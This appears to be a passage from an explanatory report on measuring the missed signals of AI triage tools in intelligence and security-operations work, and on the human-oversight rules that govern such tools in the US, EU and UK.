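A triage office can do something similar by inserting invented items among the incoming ones before the filter sees them. Suppose it plants 100, the filter passes 80, and analysts recognise 60 of those. Total recall is then 60%, with 20 items lost at the filter and another 20 missed by analysts. With 100 planted items, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. In the invented office, random sampling would take many years of reading to produce an estimate that precise.

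But the 60% applies only to the planted items, and the office can plant only threats that somebody has thought of. If its staff write 100 messages that mention explosives and real plotters use a code word, the test measures recall on the wrong messages. Analysts may also recognise planted items as fake too easily. A real suspect has old phone records, relatives and a travel history, and an analyst who finds none of these may guess that the suspect is invented.

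The test also changes what analysts read. If the office plants 10 items a day and 8 pass the filter, important-looking items become twice as common in the queue. People find a larger share of targets when targets are more frequent, so the test may overstate how well analysts do on days without planted items. An office might keep planting items solely for the extra alertness.

Staff must remove the invented items after the test. If a planted threat to a school reaches a local police force, officers may search a real building. If the threat stays in the training data, the filter learns to recognise the test writers' style.

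### Replaying old cases

In a replay, an office feeds a tool the records of a past event in their original order and counts the items the tool would have passed on. The office doesn't have to guess what a threat looks like, because the threat was real, but it has to replay the harmless items too. A fair replay of the Fort Hood case would use all 29,041 documents that the two reviewers read, because 18 messages on their own would be a sign that something was wrong. It would also need a tool with no prior information about the case, since an LLM may have been trained on news reports about Nidal Hasan and flag his name for that reason.

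Recent measurements of missed alerts come largely from recorded attacks and other test cases, because researchers know the right answers there. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an LLM agent on 794 security cases. The agent missed 14 of the 475 real incidents, or 2.9%, and raised false alarms on 85 of the 319 harmless cases. The paper compares this with human analysts, citing "SOC operational data" for its claim that they typically detect 85 to 90% of real incidents. That comparison is doubtful, because a SOC's records include an incident its analysts missed only if somebody discovers it later.

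*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* replayed four days of recorded network activity and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Five common ways of organising an LLM's investigation missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, while the researchers' own design, AIDA, missed 3.1%. In AIDA, one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides between them and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert.

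The improvement is large, but the mix of alerts limits what it shows. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of scanning, in which an attacker probes a website for hidden pages or known flaws. Two came from the intruder gaining administrator rights, which is far more serious, and three from another kind of scan. AIDA missed 7 alerts, or 3.1%, and these could have included all five of the rarer ones. It also wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, it would pass the invented office's analysts nearly 1,200 harmless items a day, more than twice as many as they can read.

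An office can also use replays to decide which alerts to sample. In four of the five approaches, the LLM dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which its searches returned no records. An empty result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place. An office that uses such a tool could therefore check more of the alerts the tool closed after an empty search.

The result also depends on what the researchers count. In the replay described in *CT0*, a general-purpose language model used as a comparison kept only 93 of 1,621 alert groups linked to attacks (5.7%), but those groups came from 21 of the 48 attack stages (44%). One surviving alert may be enough for an analyst to uncover the rest of an attack, so an office should know how many attacks had no alerts left in the queue, as well as how many items the filter discarded.

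Replays become less informative with use. If developers adjust a tool until it catches every old case, its perfect score shows only that it recognises those cases. An organisation can slow this down by withholding some cases from the developers, but most have few serious failures on record.

### Estimating the total from two searches

If two searches work independently, an office can use the overlap between them to estimate how much both missed. Ecologists count fish in this way. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one search finds 40 important items, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second search found 20 of the 40 items that the first had found, so its recall seems to be 50%. If its 30 items are half of the total, the total is 60:

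estimated total = first search's finds × second search's finds ÷ finds in common

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the two searches found 50 different items, which leaves about 10 that neither found. With numbers this small, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere between about 50 and 70.

The estimate is too low if both searches miss the same kind of item. Suppose there are another 40 important items in a language that neither search can handle. The searches still find 40 and 30 items, with 20 in common, so the office still estimates a total of 60. The real total is 100, and neither search found 50 of them.

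If the same items are hard for both searches to find, the estimate can be far too low, even when each search has some chance of finding every item. Imagine 100 important items, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each search finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 40 in all. On average they have 25 in common, 24.5 easy and 0.5 hard. The formula gives 40 × 40 ÷ 25 = 64, although the real total is 100. Together the searches find 55 items, so the office would believe they had missed about 9, when they had missed 45.

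Two classifiers that learned from the same analysts' decisions are likely to share difficulties of this kind, even if they come from different vendors. A model that checks its own work is not independent either. In the test on 1,247 alerts, an LLM that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 right answers to wrong ones. A better second search uses different information, such as reports from a partner agency or leads from officers in the field. If those sources regularly produce important items that the filter had discarded, the office knows that the filter is missing important material, even if it can't reliably estimate the total.

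In the Deal Genius case, the new search term returned 28 documents, all of them relevant, whereas the random sample of 2,397 documents contained 2 relevant ones. The other side knew two names to look for that the original search terms had left out. A targeted search is far more efficient than a random sample when somebody has a good idea of what is missing, but it gives little indication of how many other relevant documents were discarded.

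### Tying the figures to the mission

An office with an estimate of recall still has to decide whether the figure is good enough. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) offer a framework for this decision, which they developed at the RAND Corporation for the US defence department. They distinguish four roles for AI. They write that an agency would ideally trace a tool's effect all the way to national security, but because that is so hard, they judge a tool by how well it supports the next step in intelligence work.

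| Role | What the software does | What its errors can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Information prioritisation | Directs analysts to useful items | Wasted reading time and missed items |
| Collection support | Helps to choose what to collect next, such as where to point a camera | Wasted sensor time and missed intelligence |
| Automated analysis | Changes or interprets data, for example by translating and summarising intercepts | A mistaken view of the world |
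| Evaluation support | Rates reports or checks how well they cover the agency's priorities | Poor decisions about which programmes to expand or cut |

One product can have several roles. An LLM that ranks alerts and summarises each one does both information prioritisation and automated analysis, and an office should test the two roles separately.

When a system prioritises information by ranking or filtering it, the harm of a false positive can be measured as the time an analyst spends reading it. Ish and colleagues found no defensible way to quantify the harm of a false negative, because nobody can say what an unread report would have changed. Their model instead calculates what share of the useful items analysts will find for a given amount of reading, and managers then decide how much risk to accept.

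The main example is an invented imagery analyst who receives 10,000 images a day and has time to look at 100. Only 10 of the 10,000 are useful, so if she picks images at random, she finds one useful image every ten days on average. Two systems could help her.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 99% |
| Recall | 62% | 10% |
| Useful images she finds by reading 100 a day | 3 | 1 |
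| Images she must read each day to match her unaided results | 3.3 | 10 |

System 2 is more accurate than System 1 only because it dismisses useless images slightly better, and it finds a third as many useful ones. System 1 flags about 206 images, of which 6.2 are useful on average, but the analyst has time to view only about half of the 206. Ish and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the best threshold flags exactly as many items as analysts can read. A stricter threshold for System 1 would therefore probably let the analyst find more than 3 useful images.

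Which system is better can also depend on how many images an analyst has time to read. A third system might flag only 50 images, 4 of them useful. An analyst who reads 100 images a day finds about 4 useful ones with this system and 3 with System 1. If she reads 200, she still finds about 4 with the third system but about 6 with System 1. An office will therefore find a vendor's recall figure hard to use unless it also knows how many items the tool flagged to achieve it.

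The model has limits, several of which Ish and colleagues acknowledge. It treats items as either useful or useless, although one report may be critical and another merely informative. It also scores items one at a time, so it does not capture weak signals. Its numbers are invented, and an agency would have to estimate its own tool's recall before using the model, which is difficult for the reasons described above.

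Agencies also need a definition of "useful", and any practical definition will probably only approximate what they care about. Ish and colleagues mention that US intelligence officials have judged collection programmes partly by how often analysts cite their reports. Analysts cannot cite a report that a filter kept from them, so grading the filter by citations would not penalise it for withholding that report. This is another instance of the selective labels problem.

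Ish and colleagues recommend that agencies choose their measures before they build a tool and keep testing it afterwards. Earlier test results may no longer apply if an adversary fields a new model of tank that appears in none of the test images, or if the office itself changes. If the invented office lost a fifth of its analysts, for example, it could read only 400 items a day. It would then need a stricter threshold, which would make its old estimate of recall invalid.

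## How is human oversight of triage designed, and what do the rules require?

An office can place people before, after or alongside its triage tool, and each position lets them correct different mistakes. The invented office misses 4 of the 10 important items each day. The filter withholds 2 of them, and analysts read the other 2 but dismiss them. A second reader might catch the 2 that analysts dismissed, but would never see those the filter withheld.

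Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, supplied the usual vocabulary for such designs. They set out the four stages described earlier, from gathering information to carrying out an action, and used a ten-level scale for how much the computer does. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then tells the person, at level 8 it tells them only if they ask, and at level 10 it acts without any human involvement.

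A tool that closes alerts and then sends the analyst a list of them works at level 7. If she has to look the closures up herself, it works at level 8. With 60,000 closures a day there is almost no difference between the two levels, because she will not read the list.

Parasuraman and his co-authors accept high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information if the software is reliable, but advise lower levels for decisions where errors have serious consequences. Filtering counts as gathering information, so their advice could seem to let an office automate it fully. The office should therefore also consider what happens to an item after it is filtered.

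### Six ways to divide the reading

The table compares six designs in the invented office. It assumes, as before, that the filter passes 8 of the 10 important items and that a person recognises 75% of the important items she reads.

| Design | Important items found | Readings by people | What it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything, in the tool's order | 7.5 | 100,000 | Items that readers dismiss |
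| People read only what the tool flags | 6 | 500 | Withheld items and dismissed items |
| The tool decides clear cases and people read uncertain ones | Up to 6 | Up to 500 | The tool's confident mistakes |
| Two people read each flagged item separately | 7.5 | 1,000 | Withheld items |
| A second program re-reads what people dismissed | 6.75 | 550 | Withheld items |
| People can search discarded items and reopen closed ones | 6, plus what searches find | 500, plus search results | Items that nobody has a reason to look for |

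Reading every item would take 200 times the staff, so this is practical only for short queues, such as the tips that reach a small police force. When people read everything, the tool's ranking affects how long an item waits, but readers can also see which items it ranked low.

The third design becomes almost the same as the second when important items are very rare. A tool with a precision of 1.6% can hardly ever identify an item as important with confidence, so nearly all the cases it decides are harmless items that it filters out. In a queue of reported phishing emails, where more than one in ten may be malicious, the tool can also classify some emails as malicious with confidence.

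Double reading looks efficient, since 1,000 readings find as many important items as 100,000, but the figure of 7.5 depends on two conditions. First, either reader must be able to escalate an item alone. The pair then recognises 94% of the important items it sees, compared with 56% if both must agree. Second, the readers must make independent mistakes, so the second reader should see neither the tool's verdict nor the first reader's. In the Microsoft phishing trial, analysts missed far more malicious emails when they could see that the tool had cleared them.

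To have two people read each item, an office that cannot add staff has to halve the number of items it covers. Suppose the 250 highest-scoring items include 7 important ones. Two independent readers would find about 6.6 of them, slightly more than the 6 the office would find by reading 500 items once each. If both readers find the same items hard and the second catches only a third of what the first misses, they would find about 5.8, fewer than with single reading.

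A second reader also finds more items that matter, per item read, among those analysts dismissed than among those the filter withheld. If analysts escalate 6 items that matter in a day and nothing else, they dismiss 494, including 2 that matter. A second reader would find one of these for about every 330 dismissed items she read, compared with one for about every 66,000 of the 99,500 withheld items. Because checking dismissed items takes less reading for each find, an office will be tempted to check only those, which gives it no information about the filter.

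Having software recheck tips that a person has already judged, as the FBI did earlier, takes even less work. The table assumes that the program picks 50 of the 494 dismissed items for another look, and that these include one of the two that matter. The program needs a different method or different information from the filter, which already gave these items high scores. Knowing that software will recheck their decisions may also make the first readers less careful. If their recognition rate fell from 75% to 65%, nearly all of the gain would disappear.

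Search and reversal are the only additions in the table that can bring back a withheld item without someone reading the whole pile, and they work best for weak signals. When a new phone number or name becomes important, the system can automatically search for it in everything it has withheld. This requires the office to keep those items and tell analysts that the store exists. The Washington officer who assessed Nidal Hasan did not know about the database that held Hasan's messages. A closed item should also show whether a person or a program closed it. When an analyst reverses a closure, the office can look for other items that the tool closed for the same reason and correct the label before the next version is trained on it.

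### The case for automating clear cases

The best evidence for letting software decide clear cases comes from an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised January 2026). Members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. The AI, GPT-4o without web access, gave each statement a probability of being true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

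Calibration makes it easy to compare the AI with people. If x is the AI's probability that a statement is true, the AI picks the likelier answer and is right with this probability:

AI's accuracy = the larger of x and 1 − x

In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each, and the researchers measured how often participants were right when they saw each value of x. The best policy was to let the AI decide where it was more accurate than people, which was when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69. At x = 0.5, the AI could only guess, while people were right 62% of the time, so those statements went to people.

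From these results the researchers predicted the accuracy of five policies.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, and people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% |
| AI decides confident cases, and people judge the rest without its probability | 74.8% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% |
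| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% |

A second group of participants tested all five policies, and each policy's measured accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. The first two policies were statistically indistinguishable, as were the third and fourth. People without the AI did significantly worse than people who saw its exact probability. So once the AI had decided the clear cases, showing people its assessment of the others added almost nothing to accuracy.

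People did worse than the AI on confident cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided. However, Agarwal and colleagues found that this had little effect on the quality of people's information.

Keeping people involved helped only slightly. The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, less than two points below the best policy, which was still wrong on about one statement in four.

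### When the confident errors are the costly ones

In the experiment, calling a true statement false counted the same as calling a false one true, and about 65% of the statements were true. In intelligence triage, by contrast, important items are rare, and missing one can be far worse than reading a harmless one.

For example, the combined evidence against the man with five independent reports gave him about a 25% chance of being a real threat. The experiment's cut-offs treat anything below 33% as a confident "no", so the software would close his case. That decision would be wrong about one time in four, and an agency that made it routinely would be reckless.

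An office should set its cut-off by cost instead. Reading an item is worthwhile if:

chance that it matters × chance that the analyst recognises it × cost of a miss > cost of reading it

If avoiding one miss is worth 10,000 readings and analysts recognise 75% of important items, the office should read anything with more than about a 0.013% chance of mattering. The experiment's lower cut-off is roughly 2,500 times higher. If the office lacks the time to read that much, its available reading time sets the threshold, and the formula shows how much it gives up. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method can serve goals other than accuracy, so an agency could reuse it with its own weighting of misses against reading time.

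A triage office would have trouble supplying the data needed for calibration. The researchers knew the right answer for all 41,969 statements in their collection, so they could sort the AI's raw scores into 200 groups and calculate the share of true statements in each. The office has almost no verdicts on the items its filter withholds, so it cannot calibrate the low scores. If a tool reported a chance of 1 in 100,000 for items whose true chance was 1 in 10,000, the office could not detect the error from its ordinary records.

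Wikipedia statements also aren't written to deceive anyone. A capable adversary wants the tool to be confident that his message is harmless. If he succeeds, a design that sends only uncertain cases to people will keep the message from analysts, who will instead review messages from less skilled adversaries.

Automatic closure of clear cases is therefore easiest to justify where the organisation soon learns whether a decision was right and can survive a miss, as with a SOC's repeated alerts about the same backup program. For threats to life, an office could let the software raise an item's priority on its own but allow only a person to close one. That design takes a lot of reading time, so an office with a permanent backlog can use it only for a few kinds of item. For the rest, hidden checks on a sample of discarded items give the office some chance of learning where the tool is wrong despite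 high confidence.

### Showing confidence

The fourth policy in the experiment, which Agarwal and colleagues call "Stoplight", replaced the exact probability with one of three values: 24%, 57% or 81%. People did about as well with these as with the full range of probabilities, which suggests that an analyst does not need a score to two decimal places. The experiment did not test red, yellow and green labels, which might affect people differently.

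A triage office could not copy the three bands as they stand. The man with a 25% chance of being a threat would fall into the lowest band along with the backup program, and a green label on his file would be dangerously misleading. The bands have to reflect what the office would do with an item, such as act today, read it this week or keep it in case something else turns up. The wording probably matters too, because an analyst in a hurry may read "One in four people with this pattern is a threat" differently from "75% likely to be harmless", even though both give the same estimate.

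A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Agarwal and colleagues assume that people respond in the same way to a flat 70% as to an even chance that the AI's real assessment is 50% or 90%. Their data supported most of the predictions that follow from this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a participant who must answer once and move on. An analyst can order another search, so she needs to know whether the tool estimated 25% after checking every database or because half of its queries returned nothing. A display that lists the sources searched and the ones that returned no records would show her which.

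### Keeping analysts able to overrule the tool

Oversight assumes that the person could do the job without the tool, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens list loss of skill among the drawbacks of automating decisions. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from medicine, using data from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Nobody has published a similar measurement for intelligence analysts.

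Junior analysts may never develop the skill that experienced analysts risk losing. They usually learn on easy cases, and a tool that closes those leaves them with the hard ones and little idea of what ordinary traffic looks like. They can learn this from the sample of discarded items that an office reads to check its filter, because it is a cross-section of ordinary material. Regular shifts without the tool's verdicts would give both groups practice and let the office check whether their unaided judgement was getting worse.

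### United States: old rules withdrawn, new ones awaited

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the US military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It rescinds President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and "associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), because officials wrote it to fulfil a section of NSM-25.

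For "high-impact" uses of AI, the framework required agencies to develop processes and training to reduce over-reliance, such as automation bias. Agencies also had to train operators in each tool's limitations and expected failures, ensure appropriate human oversight with clear accountability, and test the tool in realistic conditions. A Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement for up to a year at a time, but had to report the waiver to the agency's head and the president's national security adviser within three days.

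It is unclear whether these duties covered a tool that ranks a queue. The framework presumed that AI was high-impact if it significantly influenced whether someone was classified as a terrorist or other threat and the result could affect that person's liberty, job or immigration status. It made the same presumption when an agency used AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence. Neither presumption mentioned the decision to leave an item unread. The general definition of high-impact AI was wider and included AI whose output was a principal basis for an action that could create significant risks to national security. A lawyer could argue that closing tips automatically fits that definition. If it does, the agency also had to document how it would measure and limit the tool's errors, which ought to include false negatives.

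NSPM-11 does not mention automation bias, and uses the phrase "human oversight" only to criticise America's competitors. It requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct them. An agency that never examines the items a filter withholds can hardly monitor the filter's outcomes, so a later policy could draw on this definition to require such checks.

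The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy law and for avoiding censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. The summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) uses stronger wording than the memorandum, calling commanders at every level "personally accountable" for these obligations. Neither version makes them accountable for a warning that a filter withheld.

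The Committee on National Security Systems and the president's budget office had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a detailed policy for governing AI in national security systems. By early October neither appeared to have published one. They may have issued it in restricted form, since NSPM-11 does not require the policy to be public. The committee was also being reorganised, because Trump ordered its re-establishment a week after signing the memorandum, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*.

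The new policy may restore some of the old framework's requirements, because under NSPM-11 its drafters must stay as close as appropriate to the budget office's April 2025 rules for civilian agencies. Those rules include human oversight and operator training for high-impact uses. Agencies' internal rules may still reflect the old framework, because under NSPM-11 agencies are to update them after the new guidance arrives. A set of standard testing methods for national security AI was due for internal review by 3 October.

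Agencies are expanding their use of AI before the policy is in place. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* quotes CIA Director John Ratcliffe as saying of emerging technologies, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach."

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justifies the change by saying that NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomes the new memorandum on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, highlighting the updated military policies and the recruitment of technical staff.

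Two former officials give the memo more qualified support in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, approves of requiring both speed and safeguards, but warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft experiments described earlier, sees more continuity than change in the memo, but doubts that this administration will carry out a policy of accountability. Both want Congress to stay involved.

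The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, is much more critical. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objects that NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect rights but gives them little information on how, whereas the 2024 framework listed prohibited uses and minimum practices. EPIC is right that the memorandum's text lacks this detail. Whether the memorandum has permanently weakened oversight depends on a policy that the public has not seen.

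The legal website Just Security criticised the old system, NSM-25, because it required agencies to report to the president or his national security adviser but not to Congress. NSPM-11 does not add a requirement to report to Congress.

### European Union: a person must review every match

The most specific legal requirement for human review in security triage applies to air travel. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking details to a national unit, whose software checks passengers against police databases and set criteria for suspicious travel. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the system. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive in case C-817/19, but only on a strict reading.

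The Court cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when staff reviewed the people the software had matched and found that at least five out of six were false positives. That is a precision of at most about 17%, roughly ten times that in the invented office. Because most matches were wrong, the Court held that the system's suitability essentially depends on the human check that follows.

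The ruling requires a person to review each match individually. States must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match is genuine, and must keep records so that others can verify the work. Authorities may not base a decision that harms someone on automated processing alone. Where the human and automated results differ, they should prefer the human result. A passenger who challenges a decision must be able to understand how the criteria work, and the judge must be able to examine them.

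The Court also ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria or their weights without human review. A tool like AACT, which updates its investigation rates after every analyst decision, might not meet that condition.

These safeguards protect people whom the software flags. The review can remove a passenger from the list but cannot add one whom the software failed to match, so it can lower recall but not raise it. The Court accepted that false negatives were possible and might limit the system's usefulness, but it cited no rate for them and did not require anyone to look for them.

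Another part of the ruling makes some missed signals harder to recover. The directive allowed states to keep every passenger's data for five years, but under the ruling they may keep records beyond six months only for people for whom there is objective evidence of a risk. If a second report about a traveller arrives in the eighth month, the booking that would have connected it to the first may already have been deleted. Still, the Court had good reason to protect the overwhelming majority of passengers, who never give rise to a second report.

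### The AI Act and its exclusion

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, which the Act calls "automation bias", and disregard or reverse that output. These duties have not yet taken effect. Experiments suggest that awareness is a weak remedy, since warnings alone do little to help people tell good advice from bad. The power to reverse an output is more useful, but people can use it only on outputs they see.

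Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border work where it would be disproportionate. Because both people must agree, the rule reduces false positives but increases misses. At the recognition rate assumed for the invented office, two independent reviewers would both confirm only 56% of the correct matches.

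Other provisions are also relevant to missed signals. Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but does not require them to use recall as the measure. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, as can happen when a filter trains on items it closed itself. The list of high-risk uses includes software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, fire or medical services. A false negative in those cases usually harms the caller, which may be why lawmakers noticed the risk.

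The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company operates it, so it does not cover triage by intelligence agencies. The Act could apply if a police force used the same program for ordinary law enforcement. Its high-risk list also does not include corporate security operations centres (SOCs) that triage their own alerts. The Act's clearest rule on automation bias therefore covers neither intelligence agencies nor corporate SOCs, the two settings that supply most of the evidence about triage.

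### United Kingdom: judges and inspectors

British agencies intercept communications in bulk under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister issues each warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. The commissioners work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge whose office later inspects the agencies.

The warrant permits collection and lists the operational purposes for which analysts may examine the collected material. An analyst may select material only if this is necessary for one of those purposes and proportionate. The government's code of practice requires her to record her reasons before she reads it, and inspectors can check these records. If she wants to search for someone known to be in the UK, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man in order to read the content of messages, her agency generally needs a separate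 warrant.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, examined Britain's previous law on bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021). It divided bulk interception into four stages: collection, automatic selection, examination by analysts, and storage and use. The Court considered that the intrusion on privacy increased with each stage, and called for safeguards throughout. It found the old law deficient because nobody independent of the government authorised the warrants, the warrant applications left out the categories of search terms, and search terms linked to individuals needed no prior internal approval.

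That order makes sense for privacy, since a message that a machine discards within seconds reveals very little about its sender. The reverse order makes sense for missed signals, because the early stages discard by far the most items and leave the least trace of them.

The Commissioner's inspections, like the law, focus on privacy. Agencies must report errors, and the Commissioner must tell the person affected about a serious error if it caused significant harm and disclosure is in the public interest. An error here means a failure to comply with the Act, such as intercepting the wrong phone, so an agency that lawfully collects a warning but never reads it has no error to report. Recall can matter indirectly, because a search that finds nothing useful is harder to justify as proportionate, but the Act does not require agencies to estimate what their searches miss. In the Manchester case,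 internal reviews and a public inquiry examined what had been missed after the fatal attack.

### Which errors the rules reach

| Rules | False positives | Protection for people flagged | Missed signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2024, rescinded | Testing, training and human oversight | Extra duties when AI helps to classify someone as a threat | Only through general duties to test tools and measure errors |
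| NSPM-11 | Testing methods, still to be published | Existing constitutional and privacy law | Only through general demands for reliable, controllable AI |
| EU passenger data ruling | Individual human review of every match | No harmful decision by software alone, and access to a court | No duty to look for them |
| EU AI Act, outside national security | Power to override, and two reviewers for biometric matches | Human oversight by trained staff | Accuracy, feedback loops and priority for emergency calls |
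| UK bulk interception law | Necessity and proportionality for each selection | Inspections and notice of serious errors | No direct duty |

The imbalance is understandable. A traveller whom the police wrongly stop knows that something has happened and can go to court, but the future victims of an attack cannot sue over a message that nobody read. Even after the attack, they may never learn that the message existed.

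A duty to look for missed signals would also conflict with some of the protections in the table. An auditor who opens 1,000 withheld messages to estimate a filter's recall intrudes on people who are almost all harmless and whom the filter had in effect left alone. Planted test messages avoid this problem because their senders are invented. An overseer could require an agency to run such tests and report the results in secret, without authorising anyone to read more real messages.
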